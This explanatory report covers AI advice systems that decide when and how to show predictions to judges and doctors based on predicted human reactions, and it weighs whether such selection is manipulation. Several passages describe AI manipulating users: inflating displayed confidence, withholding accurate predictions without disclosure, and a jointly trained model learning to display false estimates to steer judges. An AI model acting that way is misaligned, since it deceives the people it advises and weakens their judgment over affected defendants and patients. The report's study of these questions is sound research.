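# AI that selects its advice by predicted human response, and whether it informs or steers the decision-maker

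## How an AI system decides when to show its advice

Many AI systems advise people who make the final decision themselves. In the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to commit another crime or miss the court date. Similar software helps doctors assess patients and child-protection staff judge which children are in danger. The decision-maker is the person who receives the advice and formally decides. The affected person is the patient, defendant or child whom the decision concerns. The deployer is the hospital, court or agency that puts the system into use and sets or accepts its goal.

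Most such systems show their advice in every case, which this report calls full showing. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked when an algorithm should give advice at all. They proposed an advice policy, a rule that determines, in each case, whether and in what form a system shows its advice. Some advice policies rest on a reliance model, a statistical prediction of what a person will decide with and without a given piece of advice. Such a policy will sometimes withhold a relevant and accurate prediction from a doctor because doctors tend to make worse decisions when they see it. The doctor still makes the final decision, but the system has helped determine it. People disagree over whether this is help, manipulation (influence that works around a person's own reasoning or hides its aim) or paternalism (interfering with people for a good end without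 asking them).

### Why people misjudge AI advice

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, defines them in roughly this way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such definitions depend too heavily on outcomes. A doctor who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will sometimes follow wrong advice, but that doesn't necessarily mean she used poor judgment. The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than the person's own answer. By this measure, people can lose accuracy by following the AI too often, too seldom, or at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases.

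A large part of the problem seems to be that people override the AI in the wrong cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to repair one. Overriding at random would have hit correct advice three times as often as wrong advice, so participants had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. Better displays did not improve that ability, but participants agreed with the AI more. Between two of the interfaces, adherence to correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while successful rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

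Expertise gives limited protection against wrong advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and set the error rate, so these figures are not an estimate of what happens in a clinic. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that experts also tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones. It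 adds that physicians often never learn how a diagnosis turned out, which leaves them little chance to correct either habit.

Using advice well also takes knowledge that few people have. A doctor would need to know how reliable the AI is on this sort of case, how reliable she is herself, and how much of the AI's evidence she has already taken into account. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, concentrate on this overlap between the AI's evidence and the doctor's. Suppose a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence. But if the AI has only reread the doctor's scan and flags exactly the patients she flags, the probability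 stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks the overlap will count the same evidence twice and still feel 83% sure, an error economists call correlation neglect.

Radiologists seem to ignore the overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes results from Agarwal and colleagues, who fitted several models to radiologists' judgments of X-rays. In the model that fitted best, radiologists ignored the overlap and also gave the AI's information too little weight. The paper also reports an experiment with 377 US residents, who judged from photographs whether people were over 21 and then saw an AI recommendation. Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a belief they held firmly. Bayes' rule and its usual variants predict relatively small changes in those cases, so a reliance model built on the textbook formula would be wrong where advice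 has the most effect.

An ideal reasoner can ignore a useless signal and so never expects to lose by seeing one. But when gathering evidence takes effort, even good reasoning does not guarantee good decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a clinician who sees a risk score and then chooses how much further testing to do. The score can make her confident enough to stop testing. Stopping is reasonable for her, because the effort saved outweighs the expected loss in accuracy. But the patient does not benefit from the saved effort, and the treatment decision can be worse on average than it would have been without the score. The paper proves that this cannot happen when there are only two possibilities to distinguish, such as ill and healthy, and constructs a case with three in which it does.

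### The value of showing

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, derive the advice policy that leaves people with the fewest errors. Let x stand for everything known about a case before any advice appears, such as a scan and a patient's record. Write r0(x) for the human's expected error on such a case without the advice and r1(x) for the expected error with it. If an error is just a wrong answer, each quantity is the probability of a wrong answer. The value of showing, which the technical papers call the value of information, is the difference:

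V(x) = r0(x) − r1(x)

A positive value of showing means that people make fewer mistakes when they see the advice. Both terms measure human errors, so the AI's accuracy affects the value only through what people do with its output. A very accurate system can therefore have a value that is near zero or negative.

Let d(x) equal 1 if the policy shows the advice and 0 if it withholds it. The error on a case is then r0(x) − d(x)V(x), which equals r1(x) when d(x) is 1 and r0(x) when d(x) is 0. The average error under the policy is the average error people would make without advice, minus the average of d(x)V(x). The policy affects only the last term, so it minimizes the average error by showing the advice exactly when V(x) is positive.

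Advice also takes at least some of the decision-maker's time, so Giacchetta and colleagues limit the share of cases in which the policy may show it. The best policy then ranks cases by V(x) and shows advice from the highest value down, stopping when it reaches the limit or when V(x) is no longer positive. Suppose there are ten equally common types of case, four with values of 12, 8, 5 and 2 percentage points and six with negative values. With a limit of 30%, the policy shows advice for the types worth 12, 8 and 5 points. With a limit of 70%, it adds only the type worth 2 points, so it shows advice in 40% of cases. In the general form of the theorem, the cut-off is the larger of zero and the value that marks off the permitted top share of cases.

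The rule can withhold informative advice when people use it badly. Suppose that a clinician is right in 80% of a certain class of cases when working alone, but in only 76% with the AI's advice. Someone who combined her knowledge and the AI's ideally would be right in 85%. In a thousand such cases, the advice might correct her diagnosis for 60 patients and lead her to misdiagnose 100 whom she would have diagnosed correctly. Her expected error is 0.20 without the advice and 0.24 with it, so the value of showing is −0.04 and the policy doesn't show her the advice.

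It does so even though the advice contains something she lacks. Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into the gain an ideal user would get from it and a penalty for how the actual user handles it. For the clinician, the gain is 5 points (from 80% to 85%) and the penalty is 9 (from 85% down to 76%), which leaves her 4 points worse off. Real data can show a similar loss. Giacchetta and colleagues put people's accuracy at sorting a set of emails into legitimate and fraudulent at about 79% without a model's prediction and about 76% with it. The clinician's 4-point loss depends on both her and the advice. The formula takes her present habits as given, but training that cut her penalty from 9 points to 4 would make the value positive.

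### Estimating the two errors

Nobody can observe V(x) directly, because a clinician who has read the advice cannot then judge the same case as if she had not. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore estimate it much as doctors estimate the effect of a drug. Here the treatment is the advice, which goes to the decision-maker, and the outcome is whether her decision about someone else is correct. They use records in which at least two people judged each case, one with the advice and one without. They train one model on the unaided decisions to predict r0(x) and another on the aided decisions to predict r1(x). The system then estimates V(x) by subtracting the second prediction from the first.

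The paper's own version separates errors by the true answer. People may miss fraudulent emails far more often than they flag legitimate ones, and advice may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The model therefore estimates how likely each answer is to be correct and how often people get a case wrong when it is. It multiplies the two estimates for each answer and adds up the results.

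The subtraction is meaningful only if, among cases with the same x, chance determined who saw the advice. If doctors had called up the AI mainly for patients who looked worrying in ways the record omits, the aided decisions would contain more errors regardless of the advice, and V(x) would be too low. Every kind of case must also occur both with and without advice, and the people in the two groups must be comparable. Deliberate randomization is the cleanest way to get such data. For *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 142 participants make decisions with randomly chosen types of AI support, then trained their policies on the results. Even with sound data the estimate can be wrong, and Giacchetta and colleagues show that a policy built on a poor estimate can do worse than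 never showing advice. They also prove an upper limit on the damage, and this limit grows with the estimation error.

The estimate is also limited because both errors are averages over a population of decision-makers. The figure of minus 4 points for a class of cases could mean that every clinician loses 4 points, or that half lose 12 and the other half gain 4. A policy based only on the average withholds the advice from everyone, including any clinicians it would have helped.

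The system in *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) estimates how accurate an individual expert is on different cases and how likely she is to accept contrary advice, given her confidence and the confidence the AI displays. When the advice contradicts her first answer, the expected error is the chance that she accepts the advice times the chance that it is wrong, plus the chance that she rejects it times the chance that her own answer is wrong. Advice she will almost certainly reject barely reduces the expected error, however accurate it is, and still takes her time to consider. The system withholds advice when the expected improvement is too small to justify that time. It also uses this calculation when learning which advice to offer, so its choice of advice depends on how likely the advice is to persuade this expert as well as how accurate it is.

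### Two reasons for silence

A clinician who finds an empty panel where advice usually appears cannot tell from the screen why it is empty. The AI may have assigned a low probability to its best answer, or it may be confident in its answer but predict that she will use it badly. Wolczynski, Liel and their co-authors call both designs AI abstention. They distinguish the policy for withholding advice from what users are told about it, since users interpret missing advice based on the explanation they were given.

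An AI system may withhold advice because it is unsure of the answer, which requires only a model of the case, or because it predicts that the person will misuse the advice, which requires a model of the person. Predicted misuse can lead it to withhold advice even when it is certain the advice is right. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI whose advice is assumed to be error-free but which still chooses at each step whether to turn that advice on or off. In the model, the person does not always pay attention to the advice or follow it.

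A classifier's uncertainty about a case is a poor guide to whether showing advice will help. Giacchetta and colleagues tested a rule that offered support in the cases where a classifier was most uncertain, on the assumption that people need help most there. On the email data, where advice did harm on average, the rule kept showing it up to the allowed limit. The rule could not detect the harm because "uncertainty measures how hard the case is, not how much disclosure helps".

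Noti and Chen's policy falls between the two designs. They trained it on 6,250 predictions about defendants, labeling a case for advice whenever the algorithm had been more accurate than the person, and then tested it in a large pretrial experiment. The labels reflect the person's skill but not how she reacts to advice, so an accurate score counts as worth showing even if she would dismiss or misread it.

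A clinician who sees an empty panel needs to know why it is empty. If the AI has low confidence in its answer, she does well to slow down and perhaps order another test. If the AI withheld a confident answer because it predicted she would mishandle it, the case may be easy, and any extra caution would rest on a false inference. People do respond to such cues. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Bondi and colleagues that telling people the AI had passed a case to them, while hiding its prediction, could improve their performance.

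### Levers other than withholding

Withholding advice is the simplest of several ways to change how a person responds, and Gao and colleagues put them all in one framework. A physician's diagnosis depends on the signal she sees, which may be a prediction, a confidence score or a warning about reliability, so the system can optimize that signal. In the notation used above, each possible presentation s, including showing nothing, has its own expected human error rs(x), and the system picks the presentation with the lowest expected error.

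A system can also choose when to give advice. It can wait until the decision-maker has recorded her own view, as Noti and Chen's does, or limit how often it interrupts a long task. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a person who makes a sequence of decisions and follows any given piece of advice with some probability. The system incurs a fixed penalty each time it gives advice. It learns to withhold advice when the person is doing well, or when she is doing badly but is unlikely to follow it, and to give advice at the few moments when it can change the result by more than the penalty.

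A system can also vary the explanation. The policies that Buçinca and colleagues trained choose among no support, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and support that appears only on request. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the system adds a counter-explanation, an argument against its own recommendation, when it estimates that the user's trust is high. Over-reliance in those moments fell by 10% to 23%, and the benefit shrank when the counter-explanations appeared every time. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses a model of how people respond to alter the explanations themselves, rather than choose among them.

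A system most plainly changes what it tells people when it adjusts the confidence it displays. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, collected thousands of responses to AI advice on tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Participants changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers fitted one model to predict whether a person would change their answer and another to predict by how much, then searched for the confidence display that would make final answers most accurate. The recommended answer did not change. The best display made the AI look more certain than it was, although its original confidence had matched its accuracy fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that an AI modified in this way can mislead its users and say the method is unsuitable for practical use at present.

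## The case for choosing advice by its effect on decisions

A court or hospital adopts an advice system to get better decisions. On the outcome view, the best advice policy is therefore the one that leads to the best decisions for the people affected. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that designers usually build an algorithm to predict outcomes well, as if its recommendations took effect directly. In their model, the system can recommend yes, recommend no or make no recommendation, and the designer picks the rule that produces the best average outcome once people have responded to it.

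McLaughlin and Spiess divide the value of a recommendation rule into two parts: the outcome if people followed every recommendation and otherwise decided as they would have alone, and the gain or loss from what they actually do. Designers who aim only for accurate predictions leave out the second part. McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which subjects made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, each using a randomly assigned recommendation algorithm. Subjects did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure. They outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone.

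That result is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. Assisted people did best in only 16. MIT Sloan describes work by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that pooled 106 experiments and found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

### Why full showing is not neutral

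A system that simply shows people all the information it has, and leaves them to interpret it, still influences their decisions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) reviews research showing that patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. Either rate can be worked out from the other, so even a hospital that wants to tell patients everything has to choose how to word it.

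Courts face the same choice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently been doing in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. It seems to have worked by letting them share the blame for mistakes with whoever designed it.

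The amount of detail shown also affects decisions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI model's judgment together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on examples the model got wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence, or only search results, did not do worse than unaided raters on those examples. A deployer who insists on showing the model's conclusion therefore chooses a display that makes some errors more likely.

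### Who catches the AI's errors

Showing decision-makers everything leaves them to notice when the AI is wrong, and most people do this badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seem to have made more use of relevant private information. The finding supports choosing advice by its effect on decisions for most judges, but it is also a reason not to apply one policy to all of them.

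People may be least able to correct an AI when it most needs correcting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to humans because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its two leading answers helped people on the questions it got right but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. On those, people adopted the AI's wrong answers more than half the time.

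Noti and Chen found a similar problem in data from an earlier pretrial experiment. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, the person made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's. Noti and Chen suggest having the system do the monitoring instead.

The moral part of the argument is that errors by judges and doctors fall on other people. A defendant may go to jail or a patient may go without treatment, while the judge or doctor may only dislike having software decide what she sees. The clinician in the earlier example made 40 more wrong diagnoses per thousand cases with advice than without it. Her authority over those patients exists for their benefit, so on the outcome view her wish to see all the advice cannot justify the avoidable misdiagnoses, and the patients would presumably agree.

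It is also normal to fit information to the person who will use it, as a specialist does when writing to a junior colleague. The algorithm in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) does much the same when it tells a person which facts to use for a prediction. It favors facts that she can interpret correctly over ones that may be more useful but are harder to interpret.

### Noti and Chen's pretrial experiment

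The clearest test of the idea is an experiment that Noti and Chen published in 2023. They recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants, covering age, gender, race, type of offense and criminal record. Participants estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial, making 54,800 predictions in total. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what had happened, and they paid participants a bonus for accuracy.

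Chance assigned each participant to one of five arms. One group got no advice. In the other four, participants recorded their own estimate before any advice appeared and could then revise it:

- The second group always saw the algorithm's estimate.
- The third saw it in randomly chosen cases.
- The fourth saw it when a learned policy predicted that the algorithm was closer to the truth than the participant. The policy based this prediction on the defendant's description and the two estimates. The 6,250 predictions in its training data came from 250 earlier participants who had seen no advice.
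- The fifth saw it exactly when the algorithm really was closer. This policy used the known outcomes, so no court could run it, but it shows how much a perfect choice of cases could achieve.

The main measure was a quadratic score, equal to one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. The outcome was 1 if the defendant committed a violation and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of 30% for a defendant who committed no violation scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

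| Arm | Quadratic score | False positives | False negatives | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% | – |
| Always shown | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% | 0.305 |
| Shown at random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% | 0.683 |
| Learned policy | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% | 0.735 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% | 0.723 |

The learned policy beat full showing by a small but statistically significant margin. It reduced the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.219, or by about 5%, but full showing alone achieved most of the improvement over no advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so people with the learned policy still did slightly worse than if they had copied every estimate.

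Showing advice less often did not help by itself, since the random arm scored lower than showing it every time. The benefit came from choosing the cases, and the learned policy chose correctly 74.1% of the time. In 13% of all predictions, it withheld an estimate that was more accurate than the participant's. The hindsight arm outscored the algorithm by a wide margin, which suggests that participants' judgment could add accuracy and that a better policy could have preserved more of that gain.

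The experiment also gives the claim about neutrality some unexpected support. Participants without advice put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than usual. The algorithm never gave an estimate of zero. Among participants who always saw its estimates, only about 2% of their own first estimates were zero, compared with 11% under the learned policy. Constant advice had apparently taught people to imitate the algorithm and drop their useful habit of predicting zero.

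### A trade that no participant chose

The learned policy changed the kind of error people made, which the average score does not show. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a judgment of high risk, so a false positive is a defendant rated high risk who would have kept to the terms of release, and a false negative is one rated low risk who would have broken them. Compared with always showing the advice, the learned policy cut the false-positive rate from 38.0% to 22.9% but raised the false-negative rate from 41.8% to 51.4%.

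About 32.6% of the defendants in the experiment broke their terms. At these rates, a thousand such cases would include roughly 102 fewer people wrongly rated high risk and 31 more violators rated low risk. The exchange is worthwhile if missing a violator is less than about three times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would have complied. People disagree about that ratio and about who should set it. The researchers did not ask participants about this. Participants reported probabilities, the researchers chose the 30% line, and the policy's training took account only of which estimate was closer to the outcome.

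That training probably explains the shift. When a defendant complies, the lower of two estimates is always more accurate, and about two thirds of defendants comply. A policy that predicts which estimate is closer will therefore tend to favor the lower one. It will show the algorithm's estimate when doing so would lower the participant's, and often withhold it when doing so would raise the participant's. The hindsight policy lowered both error rates relative to always showing the estimate, so selective advice need not involve this trade-off. The trade-off seems to arise when a policy has to predict the outcome and its training weights all errors equally.

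Noti and Chen also report a linear score, which subtracts the gap between estimate and outcome without squaring it. On this score, the gain over always showing the advice is larger, from 0.578 to 0.622. But a person maximizes the linear score by answering zero for every defendant who is more likely than not to comply, so it also rewards advice that lowers people's estimates.

The change affected Black and white defendants differently. The false-positive rate fell from 29.7% to 13.2% for white defendants and from 45.6% to 31.9% for Black defendants. The false-negative rate rose from 38.6% to 49.8% for Black defendants, while the smaller rise for white defendants was not statistically significant. After the change, among defendants who would have complied, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk.

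### Why people accepted the advice more often

When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, participants with the learned policy adopted it exactly in 73.5% of cases, compared with 30.5% when the advice was always shown. These rates come from different sets of cases, so the gap does not necessarily indicate greater trust. Participants who always saw the advice also saw it when their own estimate was already better and rejecting the advice was sensible. The learned policy removed many of those cases, which would raise the acceptance rate even if participants' attitudes to the algorithm had not changed.

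Selection can explain only a small part of the gap, however. In the random arm, where cases were chosen by chance, acceptance still reached 68.3%, which was not statistically significantly different from acceptance under the learned policy. Within the random arm, participants who happened to see less advice accepted it more readily. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and think it could explain the gap, but their design cannot separate it from differences in how the system presented the advice. Under the learned policy, a typical message told participants that "your current prediction is likely to have high error" and advised them to improve it. In about 35% of the cases where advice appeared, the participant's estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

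Withholding some advice doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make financial decisions with an AI that either always advised or withheld advice on two randomly chosen questions. All the advice was sound. On later questions, people who rated themselves as financially expert accepted advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had withheld some earlier, and 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% and 73.4% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance of it fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session.

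### Keeping the estimate separate

Noti and Chen built a safeguard into their system. One algorithm, trained only for accuracy, estimates the defendant's risk. The advice policy is a separate model that can show or withhold the estimate but cannot change it. They say they chose not to train a single model for both jobs partly because it might learn to give biased estimates to influence people's decisions.

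Their own data show how large that bias could become. Participants who were always shown the algorithm's estimate moved on average about a third of the way toward it from their first estimate. Suppose a judge who responds in this way puts a defendant's risk at 60%, and the best available estimate is 40%. If the system displays 40%, she will settle at about 53%. To bring her to 40%, it would have to display zero. If a system is trained for the final decision and controls the number it displays, its training rewards displaying that false figure. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested a method that did something similar with displayed confidence. Noti and Chen's separation rules this out, so a judge who sees 40% can take it as the algorithm's actual estimate.

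The safeguard protects each number but does not ensure that the numbers she sees are a fair sample. If the policy tends to show estimates lower than hers and withhold higher ones, she will receive honest corrections that are mostly downward.

### What the outcome view must still answer

The evidence comes mainly from people who are not judges or doctors. Noti and Chen's participants read a few lines about each defendant and had no hearing, no lawyers and no responsibility for the result. Selective advice had only a modest advantage over showing advice in every case. Later tests, including two user studies by Giacchetta and colleagues, are relevant to how far this advantage generalizes.

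The view also needs an account of what makes a decision better. Noti and Chen assume that the person and the system have essentially the same goal, which was true of participants whose bonus depended on accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess drop that assumption. In their hiring example, the manager may prefer candidates she gets along with, while the company wants productive ones. A policy that steers her toward the company's choice may improve hiring, but it no longer only helps her avoid what she would consider mistakes.

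Even if no display is neutral, some influences may be acceptable and others not. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, draws this point from the debate over nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Whether a nudge manipulates people depends less on the need to frame every choice than on how the nudge works and whether people can see which way it steers them. Noti and Chen's participants saw the algorithm's advice only when the policy showed it. Otherwise they went straight to the next defendant, whether the algorithm agreed with them or the policy had withheld a better estimate.

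## The case that selecting true information can be manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of a crowded subway car to answer the argument that no display is neutral. Passengers in the car cannot help bumping into one another, but Jones, on the way to a job interview, takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. That bump is not excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a policy that withholds a prediction because of how a doctor will react to it needs its own defense, even if everything it shows her is true.

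### Misleading people with true statements

Paltering means misleading people with true statements. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) describes a carmaker that advertises its safety award but doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organization. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling her about real, recent crashes.

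Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, counts a true statement as deceptive when competent listeners would take it to convey something false. Other true statements mislead without conveying a falsehood. For example, one shop announces a 3% surcharge for paying by card, another describes the same prices as a discount for cash, and shoppers wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Similarly, a patient may misunderstand her treatment because her doctor gave her too much accurate detail. Cohen classes these cases as manipulation without deception, because they impair people's judgment rather than give them false information.

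Manipulation can also work on someone who sees it happening. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a daughter who sees exactly how her mother is using guilt to sway her, and gives in anyway. So a system could manipulate people even if it displays only accurate numbers and is open about its methods.

Withholding information is harder to classify, because keeping someone ignorant differs from giving her a false belief. Cohen quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who holds that withholding information can deceive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Suppose a hospital tells doctors that its AI displays every confident prediction. If the system then withholds a confident prediction because a doctor would misuse it, the empty panel falsely implies that it had none. If the hospital has said nothing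 about what the AI displays, whether the omission deceives the doctor depends on what she can reasonably expect to see.

### What makes an influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential version defines it as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Bělohrad's related view requires only that the manipulator hide their real aims. Selecting true statements can be manipulation on either view if the selection or its purpose is hidden.

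The second family treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to hold a false belief, feel an unwarranted emotion or pay too much attention to something unimportant. True statements can have all of these effects. The third family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a physician makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. Selecting information does not usually put pressure on anyone, so this family gives little reason to object to an advice policy.

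None of these accounts covers every case. Nagging is manipulative but hardly hidden, and a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works on the emotions without obviously manipulating anyone. Renzo instead proposes that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to reasons, so that she falls short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

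### Breakey's five conditions

The account that best fits an advice policy comes from Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* It begins with a conversation about abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

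- **Persuasive aim:** the speaker wants to persuade the listener of a claim.
- **Sincere thesis:** the speaker believes that the claim is true and rationally justifiable.
- **Misleading evidence:** the speaker knows something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
- **Deliberate suppression:** the speaker leaves it out for fear that it will mislead the listener.
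- **Innocent expectations:** the listener has no compelling reason to expect such an omission.

If a policy withholds a sound prediction because a doctor would misuse it, the policy easily meets the conditions about sincerity and misleading evidence. The thesis is the system's best estimate, and the reliance model predicts that the doctor would misread the prediction.

Whether withholding advice counts as suppression depends on the reason for withholding it. Breakey excuses speakers who run out of time and cover only their most important points. In the earlier example of ten types of case, a policy with a 30% limit leaves out the type worth 2 points for lack of room, which is not suppression. But it does suppress advice on the six types with negative values, because it withholds that advice on the grounds that people would use it badly. Breakey also counts it as suppression when a speaker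 puts evidence only in the fine print to hide it, so a hospital that hid the prediction behind several menus would still be suppressing it.

It is less clear that the policy has a persuasive aim. Anna had a view on abortion before the conversation began, while an accuracy policy has no stake in whether a patient is ill. But suppose the system puts the probability of disease at p, and the doctor will diagnose disease with probability a0 without the advice and a1 with it. If she knows nothing about the patient beyond what the system has on record, the value of showing is

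V = (2p − 1)(a1 − a0)

When disease is more likely than not, V is positive only if the advice makes her more likely to diagnose it. If p is 90% and the advice would lower her chance of diagnosing disease from 70% to 65%, V is 0.8 × (−0.05), or −0.04, so the system withholds the advice. A policy designed for accuracy therefore steers her in each case toward the conclusion the system rates as more likely.

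This changes if she has information the system lacks, such as how the patient looked in the examination room. Advice can then also be valuable because it helps her tell sick patients from healthy ones, and the policy need not favor either diagnosis. The policy would be closer to a variant that Breakey does not consider manipulative, in which Anna leaves out the facts only because she wants a good discussion without red herrings.

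### What disclosure changes

A doctor has little reason to expect a clinical AI system to omit information unless its policy is disclosed. Breakey lists four things that could lead a listener to expect omissions: an explicit announcement, a role such as salesperson or politician, an openly adversarial manner, or the speaker's known expertise and values. A clinical AI system normally provides none of these. If the hospital announces that the system withholds sound predictions when doctors tend to misuse them, the withholding is no longer rational manipulation, because the doctor knows she isn't getting the full story and can look elsewhere.

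The announcement has to be clear, because Breakey requires a *compelling* reason to expect omissions and thinks people can still manipulate each other when expectations are unclear. A line in a manual might not be enough. If a notice says the AI "shows advice when helpful", she could think an empty panel means the AI is unsure.

Breakey also proposes a sunlight test, which an influence passes if it can still work when the listener understands and consents to it. Rational manipulation fails this test. If Anna told Bob that she was hiding some facts about fetal development, he would probably go and look for them. A hospital has a better chance of passing, because it can explain its policy without revealing the prediction in any particular case. The policy may still work less well after it is explained if doctors start drawing conclusions from empty panels.

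Disclosing the policy does not settle whether it is right, since Breakey accepts that influence can be wrong without meeting all five conditions. Breakey objects to rational manipulation because it ignores people's consent, disrespects their ability to reason and weakens their control over their own lives. Such manipulation also leaves the original weakness in place, because a doctor who never sees the advice she misuses cannot learn to use it properly.

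These objections are weaker for a doctor than for Bob. Breakey concedes that jurors and drug-safety scientists mainly want the right answer and would accept restrictions that help them reach it. A doctor deciding about someone else's illness is in much the same position.

### Exploitation with full disclosure

*Exploitative informing*, a paper forthcoming in a philosophy of science journal, describes someone who tells the truth, hides nothing and still takes advantage of the listener. In its example, a company called BigFarm regularly asks a judge to award it land held by small farms. BigFarm is entitled to the land in 30% of cases, and the judge will rule for it if she is at least 50% confident in its claim. It offers to run a test and disclose the design and the result. The test is always positive when BigFarm is entitled to the land, and is positive in three sevenths of the cases when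 it is not.

The test is therefore positive in 60% of cases, and the company deserves to win half of those. Each positive result raises the judge's confidence in the company's claim to exactly 50%, so the company wins 60% of its cases. The judge is still right 70% of the time, as she was when she always ruled for the small farm. But her mistakes now take land from small farms instead of denying the company land it owned. The example comes from work on Bayesian persuasion, an economic model in which a sender chooses in advance what evidence a rational receiver will see.

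A disclosed advice policy has a similar structure. The doctor knows the rule, which can leave the panel empty. An accuracy policy clearly has one of the five features of exploitation that the paper identifies, because the hospital controls which evidence appears and the doctor cannot produce it herself. Like BigFarm, the policy also selects evidence for its effect on the recipient's actions, though BigFarm does so purely for its own benefit. The policy can also shift errors from one kind to another, as Noti and Chen's did.

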